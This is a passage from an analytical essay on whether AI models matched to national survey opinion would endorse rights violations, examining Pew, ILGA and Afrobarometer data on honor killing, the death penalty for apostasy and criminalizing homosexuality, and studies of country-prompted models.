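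### Who holds the view

The evidence on who approves is mixed. Pew found no consistent link with age, sex or how often people pray. In Kuwait, however, religious people, people with strong tribal ties and supporters of political Islam were more likely to support violence. The youngest generation there was the most permissive, which counts against the expectation that these attitudes will fade as older people die.

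In some countries, Pew did find large differences between Muslims who wanted sharia (Islamic law) as the law of the land and those who did not. In Tunisia, 44% of those who wanted it said that honor killing of a woman was never justified, compared with 74% of those who did not. Yet Pew notes that neither the Quran nor the hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad, condones honor killing. A model built to represent Islamic scripture could therefore give a different answer about honor killing from one built to represent Muslim opinion.

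The review *Honor Killings in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* reports that among 856 ninth-graders in Amman, about twice as many boys as girls found honor killing acceptable. Support was higher in less educated families and among boys whose fathers disciplined them harshly. In *Palestinian students' attitudes toward honor killing crimes*, Jabali, Hamamra and Ayyoub (2025) surveyed only 178 students at one West Bank university. They also found stronger support among men, but the averages on killing women were close: 2.42 for men and 2.32 for women on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many students justified killing people over extramarital sex but largely opposed violence against women over non-sexual contact with men, a distinction that a single percentage for "honor killing" conceals.

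### Advice to someone at risk

Suppose a developer matches a model to the answers Jordanians gave Pew. A woman in Amman writes to the model that her brother has found messages from a man on her phone and that she is afraid to go home.

A model that gives the most common answer would tell her that killing her is never justified. "Never" was the most common answer about women in 21 of the 23 places. In the other two, Iraq and Afghanistan, the model would answer "often". A model that samples from the Jordanian answers would tell her, in about two conversations out of five, that killing her is sometimes or often justified.

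Even the answer that honor killing is "never" justified is little help to a woman who fears her family will kill her. She needs to know whether to go home tonight, who could take her in, and whether the police would protect her or call her father. Pew's respondents were judging a practice, and their answers don't show what they would tell her. A man who answered "sometimes" might still hide his own niece. Advisers also have duties that survey respondents don't. For example, a lawyer who thinks adultery should be a crime still has to defend a client accused of it.

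Her situation may also differ from the one in Pew's question. Pew's report refers to women who stand "accused", but interviewers described a woman who had actually had sex outside marriage. Jabali and colleagues write that in real cases, gossip alone can serve as a justification. In Kuwait, a man killed his sister Sheikha al-Ajmi, a security guard at the national assembly, in December 2020. The Economist's *Arab governments are doing too little to end honour killings* (2021) reports that some people attributed the killing to her job and others to her wish to marry outside the clan. Someone who told Pew that killing is sometimes justified for adultery might have been appalled by a killing for either reason.

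National opinion is also a poor measure of her danger. Gibbs, Said and colleagues (2019), in *Factors associated with ‘honour killing’ in Afghanistan and the occupied Palestinian Territories*, asked women whether there had ever been an honor killing in their own family. In Afghanistan 2.3% said yes, compared with 7.7% in the Palestinian territories, although approval in Pew's survey was much higher in Afghanistan. The Afghan women were all taking part in a trial, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable, and some women may not have reported a killing. Still, most people who condone these killings evidently never commit one, and a threat from her brother is better evidence of her danger than any national percentage.

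The same applies where the majority condemns the practice. *UK Reports Second Consecutive 7 Percent Increase in 'Honor'-Based Abuse Offenses* (Camp, 2026) describes a continuing rise in recorded offences in Britain. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but a British woman with a violent family isn't safe just because most British people would take her side.

Good advice still depends on local knowledge. The Economist found that most states in the Middle East and North Africa punished honor killings more lightly than other murders. In Kuwait at the time, a man who killed his wife after catching her in adultery faced at most three years in prison. A good adviser would know this before sending a woman to the police, and that an uncle or a neighbour might side with her brother. A model can use surveys as evidence of what the people around her may believe without adopting those beliefs.

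Her brother might also ask the model whether he would be right to kill her. The model could report the split in opinion without taking a side, and accurately tell him that 41% of Jordanian Muslims called such killings sometimes or often justified, but he could take that figure as permission if he were looking for it.

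## The death penalty for leaving Islam in Pew's survey

Pew Research Center also asked Muslims whether they favoured or opposed "the death penalty for people who leave the Muslim religion". Leaving a religion is usually called apostasy, and a person who does it is an apostate. Pew asked this question in 37 of the survey's 39 countries and territories, all except Morocco and Uzbekistan.

Respondents could only favour or oppose the penalty. Because there was no scale, the earlier doubts about what a 2 or a "rarely" means don't arise, and anyone who answered "favour" was endorsing a law. This is therefore the most direct evidence so far for premise 2 of the objection, that some majorities endorse a rights violation. But the format is crude, because respondents couldn't say that they wanted a fine or a prison term instead, or that they would execute only apostates who campaign against Islam.

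Even with such a simple question, three different figures for Egypt are in circulation: 86%, 64% and 88%.

### Where the Egyptian figures come from

The 86% comes from a chart in the body of Pew's report that covers only Muslims who want sharia to be the official law of the land. In Egypt, 74% of Muslims wanted this.

The 64% figure comes from a Washington Post article from May 2013, which the religious-news site WWRN reposted as *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty*. The article multiplied the two percentages (0.74 × 0.86 = 0.64), noting that Pew had published no direct figure for all Muslims. The result is the share who both want sharia as law and favour executing apostates. It excludes people who favour the penalty without wanting sharia as law, so it is a lower bound on support.

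Pew published the direct figure in the full results at the back of its report. Among all Egyptian Muslims, 88% favoured the death penalty for leaving Islam, 10% opposed it and 1% gave no answer. Pew adds a note to any question that interviewers asked only some respondents, and this question has none.

People kept citing the 64% figure. When the American comedian Bill Maher said on television in 2014 that about 90% of Egyptians held this view, several commentators replied that the correct figure was 64%. Maher was wrong to say "Egyptians", because Pew had asked only Muslims, but his number was much closer than theirs.

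The next table gives each version of the figure, in percent. The second column shows the press calculation, and the last shows the share of everyone interviewed, assuming no non-Muslim favours the penalty.

| Country or territory | Muslims who want sharia as law | Muslims holding both views | All Muslims | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 86 | 64 | 88 | 79 |
| Jordan | 82 | 58 | 83 | 80 |
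| Afghanistan | 79 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Pakistan | 76 | 64 | 75 | 72 |
| Palestinian territories | 66 | 59 | 62 | 62 |
| Malaysia | 62 | 53 | 58 | 36 |
| Bangladesh | 44 | 36 | 43 | 38 |
| Iraq | 42 | 38 | 41 | 39 |
| Tunisia | 29 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Lebanon | 46 | 13 | 17 | 10 |

The choice of base makes little difference in Afghanistan, where 99% of Muslims wanted sharia as law. In Lebanon, the same interviews yield 46% or 10% depending on the base, because only 29% of Muslims there wanted sharia as law and many Lebanese are not Muslims.

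The press calculation is fairly accurate for Tunisia and Lebanon, where few people favour the penalty without also wanting sharia, but very inaccurate for Egypt. If 64% of Egyptian Muslims hold both views and 88% favour the penalty, the other 24 points must come from the 26% who did not say they wanted sharia as law, so more than nine in ten of that group must favour executing apostates. The equivalent figure is about 85% in Jordan and about a third in Malaysia.

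The published tables don't explain this strange result. The wording of the sharia question may explain it, because Pew asked about *making* sharia the official law. Egypt's constitution already named the principles of sharia as the main source of legislation, and 39% of Egyptian Muslims told Pew that their laws followed sharia at least somewhat closely. Some of those who didn't favour the change may have thought it unnecessary. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that Egyptians who don't ask for sharia reject its harshest penalties.

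### How many majorities, and how firm

A majority of Muslims favoured the death penalty in seven of the 37 places: the first six in the table and Djibouti (62%). A majority opposed it in 27, including Turkey (8% in favour) and Kazakhstan (1%). In Bangladesh, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, neither side reached half.

Attitudes to apostasy don't match attitudes to honor killing. Iraq had one of Pew's two majorities for killing women who dishonor their families, but only 41% of Iraqi Muslims would execute apostates. In Jordan, 41% supported honor killing and 83% supported executing apostates. A model that assumed all conservative Muslim countries share one outlook would be wrong about at least one of these two.

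Pew Research Center's *Muslim Publics Divided on Hamas and Hezbollah* (2010) reports an earlier survey that can serve as a check, based on interviews in seven countries in April and May 2010. Pew asked about *making* the death penalty for leaving Islam the law of the country.

| Muslims in | Favour, 2010 | Favour, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 86% | 83% |
| Egypt | 84% | 88% |
| Pakistan | 76% | 75% |
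| Nigeria | 51% | 29% (2008–2009) |
| Indonesia | 30% | 16% |
| Lebanon | 6% | 17% |
| Turkey | 5% | 8% |

The findings of majorities in Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan are well supported. Two separate samples, asked slightly different questions, gave results within four points of each other. This agreement is also evidence that 64% is not the right figure for all Muslims in Egypt or Pakistan.

In Nigeria, support for the penalty was 29% in one survey and 51% in the other, no more than two years apart, a gap too large for sampling error alone to explain. The wording may have contributed, since 12 northern states had recently brought in sharia criminal law and "making it the law" was a current political question there. In the survey that found 51% support, Pew Research Center also found a split by sex, with 58% of Nigerian Muslim men favouring the penalty and 54% of women opposing it. A developer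 who wanted to know whether most Nigerian Muslims endorse executing apostates could get either answer, depending on which survey or sex they chose.

Some respondents may also have hidden their views. Some hadith state or imply that the penalty for apostasy is death. A respondent who disagrees has to say so to a stranger, perhaps with relatives listening, and in some countries might worry that saying so would sound like apostasy. That pressure would inflate support. It seems unlikely to account for most of an 88% result, but the interviews used only a direct question, so nobody can say how much it added.

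No later survey appears to have repeated the question across these countries. Every figure here is therefore at least fourteen years old.

### From Muslims to residents

An AI that represented Malaysians would have to represent the country's many non-Muslims too. Most Malaysian Muslims favour the death penalty for leaving Islam, but it almost certainly lacks majority support in the country as a whole. Pew interviewed 1,983 people there, including 1,244 Muslims. If 58% of those Muslims favour the penalty, they make up about 36% of the whole sample. Pew didn't ask non-Muslims the question, but for the national figure to reach half, more than a third of Malaysia's Buddhists, Christians, Hindus and other non-Muslims would have to favour executing Muslims who convert, in many cases to their own religions.

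By the same calculation, Egypt still has a majority in favor of the death penalty. Muslims were 1,798 of the 2,000 people interviewed there, and 88% of them is 79% of the sample. Jordan, Pakistan, Afghanistan, the Palestinian territories and Djibouti also still have majorities in favor. Nigeria would not, even using the higher figure, because only about half its people are Muslims.

Kazeev and Phan write that majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support this penalty. On Pew's evidence, they are right about six places but wrong about Malaysia, if "majority" means a majority of the country. A critic of the objection can dismiss premise 2 for wife-beating in Tajikistan by rereading the questionnaire, but not for the death penalty in these six places.

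Using national totals can harm minorities on other questions, though. In Malaysia, including non-Muslims lowers the national level of support for a penalty that would apply only to people who leave Islam, but on another question non-Muslims might be outvoted. The idea of representation doesn't determine whether the relevant population is the country, the religious community or the people a law would apply to.

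### The same Muslims on religious freedom

In its summary, Pew reports that most Muslims favour religious freedom for people of other faiths, even in many countries with strong support for sharia. Its leading example is Pakistan, where 96% call it "a good thing" that non-Muslims can practise freely.

The 96% also covers only the 75% of Pakistani Muslims who said people of other religions were "very free" to practise in Pakistan. Interviewers asked that question first, and then asked whether this was good or bad. As a share of all Pakistani Muslims, the figure is 72%.

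The restriction matters in Egypt because only 31% of Egyptian Muslims thought non-Muslims were very free to practise their religion. Of those, 77% called this good, which is 24% of all Egyptian Muslims. WWRN's article left out this restriction and reported that more than 75% of Egyptians support religious freedom. Another 23% of Egyptian Muslims said non-Muslims were "somewhat free" and called that good, but they might have been approving of either the freedom or the limits on it. A further 12% said non-Muslims were not free and called that good.

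The shares who gave each answer add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both. The last column shows the smallest possible share who did.

| Muslims in | Favour death for apostates | Say others are "very free" and call it good | Gave both answers, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 75% | 72% | 47% |
| Jordan | 83% | 46% | 29% |
| Egypt | 88% | 24% | 12% |
| Malaysia | 58% | 50% | 8% |

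At least 47% of Muslims in Pakistan both welcomed religious freedom for non-Muslims and wanted apostates executed, so the tension there exists within individuals' views as well as between liberals and conservatives.

The two answers are consistent if religious freedom means that each community may keep its own religion. A Pakistani can think that Christians should worship as they please and that Muslims may not become Christians. Among Pakistani Muslims who wanted sharia as law, 64% said it should apply only to Muslims, which fits this reading. In Egypt, only 25% of the same group said so, and 74% wanted it to apply to everyone. WWRN's article instead calls the two answers a contradiction and traces it to the first Muslims, a community under siege for whom abandoning the faith was akin to treason.

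This conception conflicts with Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. By that standard, these respondents accept only part of the right, since they support the death penalty for people who leave Islam.

### Which answer should the model give?

Suppose a man in Lahore who grew up Muslim has started going to church and asks a chatbot whether he is doing something wrong. As a member of another religion, he has a freedom that most Pakistani Muslims welcome, but three-quarters of them also support executing people who, like him, have left Islam.

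A model matched to the survey one question at a time would reproduce both distributions and score perfectly despite the problem, because the usual scoring methods compare each question separately and then average the results. The model's answer to the man would depend on how he phrased his question. It would usually approve if he asked whether Christians should be free to worship in Pakistan, but it would usually recommend death if he asked what should happen to someone who leaves Islam.

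When respondents' answers conflict, the apostasy question should be taken as the better guide to what they meant, because it describes the man's case and the freedom question doesn't. A developer might prefer the general principle on the grounds that people's commitments to freedom run deeper than their views on a particular penalty, but the survey doesn't support this. Many people answered the two questions differently, so quoting the 96% does little to answer the objection.

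Another approach is to ask what people would say if someone pointed out the tension. Philosophers often treat people's considered views, formed by trying to reconcile their principles and judgements, as better evidence of their values than first reactions. Some Pakistanis might decide that freedom covers converts too, while others might decide that they had been too generous to Christians. Researchers could find out by putting the two questions side by side, letting people discuss them, and asking again. Until someone does that, developers who assume the liberal outcome are attributing their own values to Pakistanis.

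Pew Research Center found in 2010 that support for harsh punishments coexisted with support for democracy. In Jordan, 69% of Muslims said democracy was preferable to any other kind of government, as did 59% in Egypt. In most of the seven countries, people who favoured executing apostates were no more likely than others to justify suicide bombing. A model that inferred support for terrorism from the apostasy answer would therefore misrepresent the views of most of the people it was meant to represent.

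Respondents who value democracy might reasonably say that a model should follow the laws their representatives pass rather than survey answers. That proposal gives quite different results.

### What the law says

Most of the countries with the highest public support for the penalty do not have it. The National Secular Society's *Death sentence for apostasy in nearly a dozen countries, report says* (2021) lists ten countries where apostasy was punishable by death: Afghanistan, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritania, Nigeria, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Pew asked its apostasy question in only three of them, Afghanistan, Malaysia and Nigeria. Egypt and Jordan, which have the highest support in the survey, are not on the list.

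Pakistan is absent too, but it has a death penalty for blasphemy. The National Secular Society points out that the threshold for blasphemy there is low, so a person could in effect face death for converting or expressing atheism.

This is why counts differ. Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026) counts 12 countries where a court can impose death for apostasy or blasphemy. That doesn't mean two countries have joined the earlier ten. *Killing in the Name of God*, a Monash University report, found at least 12 states with a death penalty for religious offences of any kind, and as many as 21 that criminalised apostasy as of 2019. Evidently, many states that criminalise leaving Islam don't make it punishable by death.

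A country can be on the list without carrying out executions. Malaysia is there because individual states have passed codes that include the death penalty for apostasy, though federal law prevents them from carrying it out. Apostates can also face legal consequences in countries that aren't on the list. In 1995 an Egyptian court declared the scholar Nasr Abu Zayd an apostate and annulled his marriage against the couple's wishes, and they left the country.

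A model that followed Egyptian law would therefore not recommend executing apostates, while one that followed Egyptian Muslims' survey answers would do so almost nine times in ten. Egypt's laws may reflect the autocrats who made them more than the public, but an elected parliament did not enact the penalty either. The interviews took place in late 2011, during an election that an Islamist party won, and a court ruling dissolved the new parliament some months later. People can tell an interviewer that they favour a law without wanting it enough to press for it.

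In Afghanistan, the law on apostasy matches public opinion. Guidance from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026) states that apostasy is punishable by death under the Taliban. A court code issued this year reportedly permits killing people who "defend false beliefs contrary to Islam" or who invite others to such beliefs, though the agency had no information on whether courts apply it. A developer who used statutes instead of surveys would still produce a model that endorses killing Afghan converts.

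Afghanistan has very few recorded cases because, according to the EUAA, leaving Islam is taboo and converts keep quiet about it. The Taliban have published no policy of hunting down converts, because people generally expect converts' own families to kill them. *Killing in the Name of God* counts court executions and also extrajudicial killings that a state commits or is complicit in. Figures for executions alone would make Afghanistan look far safer for converts than it is.

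Pew recorded all 1,509 people it interviewed in Afghanistan as Muslims. Any convert among them would have had to confess a capital offence to a stranger to be counted as anything else, so the 79% comes from a sample in which the people facing the penalty could not safely identify themselves.

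## Homosexuality: moral disapproval and support for criminal law

Kazeev and Phan cite surveys that find "rejection majorities" on homosexuality across much of the Middle East, North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia. They write that an AI accommodating such a majority might treat same-sex attraction as an illness. They also give the number of countries that criminalize same-sex acts.

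This treats two separate opinions as one. A person can believe that homosexuality is a sin without wanting it prosecuted. The difference matters because premise 2 of the objection requires a majority that endorses a rights violation. Disapproval, however hurtful, doesn't by itself violate anyone's rights, but prosecution does. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, but in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) the UN Human Rights Committee held that a ban on sex between consenting men violated the right to privacy.

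### Wrong, unaccepted or illegal

The World Values Survey measures attitudes to homosexuality with the same ten-point card it uses for wife-beating. "Homosexuality" is sixth in the list of actions, between accepting a bribe and prostitution. Respondents hear only that word, so they must decide whether it means an attraction, a sexual act or a way of life, and then how "justifiable" it is. Researchers often use this item to score models, but it has the familiar problem of unlabelled numbers and doesn't measure opinions about the law.

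Pew Research Center uses two clearer questions. In the first, people choose one of three labelled answers: homosexuality is morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 results for 25 countries. In the second, people choose between "Homosexuality should be accepted by society" and "Homosexuality should not be accepted by society". *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (Poushter and Kent, 2020) reports the 2019 results for 34 countries. Interviewers didn't explain what acceptance meant, so it could cover anything from not jailing gay people to letting them marry.

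Few cross-national surveys include questions about criminal law. The best-known are two online surveys by the polling company RIWI and ILGA, an international federation of lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex organisations. In the first, ILGA (2016) asked people in 54 countries how much they agreed that "Being gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender, or intersex should be a crime". It also asked whether adults "should be allowed to have private consensual same-sex relationships".

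The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave the hostile answer to each of the four questions. The ILGA columns combine "strongly" and "somewhat" responses.

| Country | Morally unacceptable (Pew, 2025) | Society should not accept it (Pew, 2019) | Should not be allowed in private (ILGA, 2016) | Should be a crime (ILGA, 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96 | 91 | 52 | 59 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 80 | 72 | 38 |
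| Kenya | 80 | 83 | 55 | 46 |
| Turkey | 80 | 57 | 48 | 31 |
| India | 59 | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| South Africa | 49 | 38 | 33 | 22 |
| United States | 39 | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| Brazil | 28 | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 11 | 25 | 22 |

The gap is widest in Indonesia, where almost everyone called homosexuality morally unacceptable but only 38% said it should be a crime, and 37% said it should not. In Turkey, 80% disapproved, yet more people opposed criminalization (48%) than supported it (31%). A model that inferred majority support for criminalization from moral disapproval would be wrong about both countries.

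Pew's two questions also measure different things. In the United States, 72% said in 2019 that society should accept homosexuality, and 39% said in 2025 that it was morally wrong. Because those shares add up to 111%, at least one American in ten holds both views, unless opinion changed a good deal between the two surveys.

### Where most people want a criminal law

ILGA found majorities for criminalization in four of the 54 countries: Nigeria (59%), Ghana and Pakistan (54% each) and Uganda (53%). In 11 countries, a majority opposed allowing private same-sex relationships. Only Nigeria and Uganda had a majority on both questions.

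Ghana and Pakistan are doubtful cases. In Ghana, 42% said private relationships should not be allowed, 12 points fewer than said being gay or trans should be a crime. The difference in Pakistan was 11 points. It makes little sense to want something treated as a crime without wanting to forbid it. Some respondents agree with almost any statement they are shown, which would inflate support for both "should be a crime" and "should be allowed". The statement about crime also covers trans and intersex people, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of them.

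The evidence for Uganda is stronger because a separate national survey supports it. Afrobarometer's *Uganda a continental extreme in rejection of people in same-sex relationships* reports that Ugandans of all ages and education levels overwhelmingly think such relationships should be illegal. It also reports that 94% would dislike having a gay neighbour, the least tolerant result among 37 African countries in 2021–2022.

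In most other places, majority support for criminalization can only be inferred from disapproval. In Lebanon, 85% told Pew that society should not accept homosexuality, as did 72% in Tunisia, but ILGA's 2016 survey, which asked about criminalization, covered neither country. In the countries it did cover, majority disapproval often came without majority support for a criminal law. Support for such a law was 47% in Jordan, 44% in Egypt and 39% in Morocco, although about two-thirds of respondents in each country opposed allowing private relationships.

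A defender of the objection could reply that "should not be allowed" already expresses support for a ban, so Indonesia, Jordan, Egypt and Morocco would count as examples again. That reading is possible because the wording leaves open who would forbid homosexuality, but respondents may have had families or religious authorities in mind. ILGA interprets the gap as the difference between what people would permit and how far they want the law to go. Given the 72% in Indonesia, Indonesians certainly can't be described as tolerant in private and stern only in public. But when a model has to answer whether homosexuality should be a crime, the question that mentions a crime is better evidence.

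A year later, ILGA changed its question to ask whether people in same-sex relationships "should be charged as criminals" (Carroll and Robotham 2017, *Minorities Report 2017*). This fixed a flaw in the earlier wording, which asked about criminalizing being gay rather than any conduct. Across the 77 countries and territories surveyed, 28.5% agreed and 49% disagreed. Even in the 25 places that already criminalized same-sex acts, supporters were not a majority on average, with 42% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Regional support barely changed from the previous year, going from 44% to 45% in Africa and from 34% to 33% in Asia. The mix of countries also changed, but nothing suggests that the earlier wording had badly misled respondents.

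### How good the online figures are

RIWI surveys internet users who land on unused or mistyped web addresses. Respondents don't have to tell a stranger what they think, which is an advantage on this subject. But the method misses people who are offline, who made up a large part of the population of Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda in 2016. People online there were probably younger and better educated than average. Poushter and Kent found that younger and better educated people were more accepting of homosexuality in most countries, so the ILGA figures may understate support for criminal law in poorer countries.

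The British results also suggest that some survey answers may be unreliable. In 2016, 22% of British respondents told ILGA that being gay or trans should be a crime. Three years later, only 11% told Pew that society should not accept homosexuality. Few people in Britain are likely to accept homosexuality and also want it prosecuted, so some of the 22% may have clicked carelessly or as a joke. The 2017 sample looks unusual too: about 21% of women and 16% of men said they were attracted to their own sex or to both sexes. The subject may have drawn in gay and bisexual people, or some respondents may have misread the question.

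Careless answers pull every country's results towards the middle, which would make Britain look harsher than it is and Nigeria milder. They can't easily explain the Indonesian gap, though, because the 72% and the 38% come from the same survey, with the same share of careless respondents. So the ILGA data show that many people who condemn homosexuality don't want it prosecuted, but can't establish whether support for prosecution in Ghana or Pakistan is just above or just below half. A developer who needed to know would have to commission a face-to-face survey that asks the direct question.

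### The law in late 2026

As of May 2026, 65 United Nations member states criminalized consensual same-sex acts, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month*. Niger joined them in June (Stewart, 2026, *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison*). In November the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Trinidad and Tobago, struck down that country's ban (Erasing 76 Crimes, 2026, *Court overturns gay sex ban in Trinidad and Tobago*), which brought the total back to 65 (Stewart, 2026, *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*). Kazeev and Phan's figure of 67 is from 2023.

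Seven countries have the death penalty for same-sex acts, according to an earlier ILGA count reported by OUTinPerth, an Australian news site. They are Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Uganda (for some acts only) and Nigeria (in northern states only). The legal position is uncertain in five more countries (Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates), according to MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*.

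Laws have moved in both directions since the start of 2024:

| Harsher | More lenient |
|---|---|
| Iraq wrote its existing practice of prosecution into law (2024) | Dominica decriminalized (2024) |
| Mali criminalized for the first time (December 2024) | Namibia's High Court struck down its ban (June 2024) |
| Trinidad and Tobago's ban returned on appeal (2025) | Saint Lucia decriminalized (2025) |
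| Burkina Faso criminalized for the first time (2025) | Botswana deleted provisions that its courts had already struck down (by May 2026) |
| Senegal toughened its law (by May 2026) | Trinidad and Tobago's ban fell again (November 2026) |
| Niger criminalized (June 2026) | |

Ghana's parliament has also passed a bill against gay and trans people, and ILGA World reports that Turkey's government is working on a law against "conduct contrary to the biological sex". The effects of such laws can be quick. In October 2026, a court in Mali sentenced two men to a year in prison each, the first sentences under the country's new law. Manoël-Florisse (2026, *Mali*) also reports that two other men suspected of being gay were murdered in the capital, Bamako, earlier that month.

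These laws are poor evidence of what people think. Outright International's *Global Map* traces 48 of the 65 states' laws to colonial rule or its influence. Military governments run Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, so none of the three new bans shows what voters there wanted. Judges in Trinidad and Tobago removed the ban, restored it and removed it again. Only 20% of respondents there had supported criminalisation in ILGA's 2016 survey, the same share as in Jamaica, which still has its ban. Jordan has no ban on same-sex acts, but 47% of respondents there supported one.

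Law can also be more permissive than public opinion. Dionne and Dulani (2020) note in *African attitudes toward same-sex relationships, 1982–2018* that several African states have legalized same-sex relationships since 1998, although attitudes remain generally negative. Namibia's judges held that "enforcement of the private moral views of a section of the community", even a majority, did not justify making an act criminal. Afrobarometer's *In mostly Christian Namibia, same-sex rights face barriers* found in 2024 that 64% of Namibians opposed equal rights for people attracted to their own gender. The published results don't cover whether respondents wanted them prosecuted, which is a separate question.

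### How fast opinion moves

Surveys on some of these questions can go out of date within a few years. In the United States, the share who said society should accept homosexuality rose from 49% in 2007 to 72% in 2019. In India it rose from 15% to 37% in five years. Between 2002 and 2019 it rose from 25% to 44% in South Korea and from 33% to 54% in South Africa. In Kenya it rose from 1% to 14% over the same period, a large relative increase, but most respondents still did not say society should accept homosexuality.

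Moral judgements have sometimes changed much less. The Advocate's *About four in ten Americans still view homosexuality as immoral, survey finds* reports that 39% of Americans disapproved in 2025, compared with 37% in 2013, although Pew changed the wording for Americans from "morally unacceptable" to "morally wrong" in the later survey. So the rise in acceptance there doesn't seem to come mainly from people deciding that homosexuality is morally fine. In South Africa, however, disapproval fell from 62% to 49% over the same twelve years, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*.

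Opinion doesn't always move towards acceptance. The polling company Ipsos (2025) found that average support for same-sex marriage or other legal recognition fell from 74% to 69% across 23 countries between 2021 and 2025. In Peru it dropped 20 points, to 48%. A developer can't correct old data by assuming every country becomes more liberal at a steady rate.

In 2002, 33% of South Africans said society should accept homosexuality, so a model matched to that survey and built to give the majority view would say that society should not. By 2019, 54% said it should. The model would then have the majority view wrong but still get a respectable score on the usual similarity measure. If all answers other than "accepted" are counted together, the 2002 answers split 33/67 and the 2019 answers 54/46, which gives a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82.

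Even an up-to-date national figure can be far from the views of particular age groups. In South Korea in 2019, 44% of people said society should accept homosexuality, but the figure was 79% among those aged 18 to 29 and 23% among those aged 50 and over. If a Korean chatbot's users are mostly young, matching it to the national figure would make its answers less accepting of homosexuality than its users are.

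### Is it wrong, should it be a crime, and what about my son?

Suppose a father in Izmir asks these three questions of a model matched to Turkish opinion. The model would answer the first by saying that homosexuality is morally unacceptable. It would give this answer every time if it always chose the most common view, or in four conversations out of five if it sampled views in proportion to how many people hold them. The answer would offend many people, but most Turks agree with it.

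The same model would lean towards no if asked whether homosexuality should be a crime. If it sampled from ILGA's answers, it would answer yes in about three conversations out of ten, answer no in about five and express no view in the other two. A father who heard the model's answer on morality and assumed that most people in his country also supported criminalization would be wrong.

He most needs help with his third question, and the closest survey evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Many in middle-income countries are uncomfortable* (2025). In 2024, interviewers in 15 countries asked adults whether they would feel comfortable, uncomfortable or neither if a child of theirs "came out as gay or lesbian". About nine in ten or more were uncomfortable in Turkey, Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In Brazil, 38% were uncomfortable and 41% comfortable, and in the Philippines, 43% were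 uncomfortable and 42% comfortable.

"Uncomfortable" describes a feeling, but the father asked what to do. Pew warns that people may have given this answer because they feared for the child's safety. One father might be so ashamed that he wants his son out of the house, while another might fear that somebody will attack his son. Both would tell Pew they were uncomfortable, but they would act in opposite ways. If a developer turned that answer into "send him away" or "take him to be cured", the developer would be inventing the advice and presenting it as Turkish opinion.

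Survey questions about neighbours come closer to measuring conduct. In the 2017 ILGA survey, 29% of respondents in criminalizing states said they would try to change a gay male neighbour, compared with 9% elsewhere. But a developer can't infer from these answers how people would treat their families. In Namibia, 51% said they would like having gay neighbours or wouldn't care, while 58% said they would reject a friend or relative who was attracted to the same gender.

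Uganda has survey data on the father's question. Afrobarometer found that Ugandans overwhelmingly say they would report a family member or close friend to the police for homosexual activity. A model matched to that finding would tell a father in Kampala to report his son, in a country that punishes some same-sex acts with death. The earlier ways of avoiding such a conclusion don't work well here, because the majority is large, the question was direct, and the answer is an action that would put a particular person in danger. The strongest remaining doubt is whether people would do what they told an interviewer, since it is easier to say you would report a hypothetical relative than to report your own son.

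A father who believes homosexuality is wrong can get useful advice without first giving up that belief. He needs to know what the police could do to his son, who else has found out, and whether the boy is safe at school. If a relative recommends a clinic that promises a cure, the father should hear that the World Psychiatric Association considers such treatments ineffective and potentially harmful. In Kampala, he has reason to keep quiet because most people say they would report his son.

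## Prompting a model to answer as a given country

The models in the earlier examples reproduced survey answers perfectly. A developer with a real model has to specify whose views it should represent, and the simplest way is to name a country in the prompt. On average, this moves the model's answers towards that country's survey results. But most researchers publish scores averaged over many questions, so there is little direct evidence of how models answer questions about wife-beating, apostasy or punishing gay people when prompted this way.

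Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model how someone from each of six countries would answer the 2,556 survey questions in their GlobalOpinionQA dataset. They wrote the start of the model's reply, ending in "my answer would be", and recorded how probable each answer letter was as the next word. A reply that begins this way can hardly become a refusal, so the method yields an opinion even where the model would normally decline to give one.

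When the prompt named a country, the model's answers overall were most similar to that country's, but individual answers could still be far off. For example, about 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% when the prompt named no country and 73.9% when it was asked how a Russian would answer, so its estimate went from far too low to more than twice the Russian figure. With all other answers grouped together, the Jensen-Shannon similarity to Russian opinion barely rose, from 0.61 without the country to 0.63 with it.

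The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity and concluded that most Russians would object. Durmus and colleagues treat this as a stereotype. The same kind of error on a rights question would make a divided country appear united behind the harsher view. The paper includes few answers about rights. One of them, given without a country prompt, called headscarf bans a bad idea because the state should respect religious freedom.

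### The cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) extended country prompting to 107 countries and territories and tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt began by telling the model it was "an average human being born in [country]" and living there. It then told the model to reply with a number or option and no reasons.

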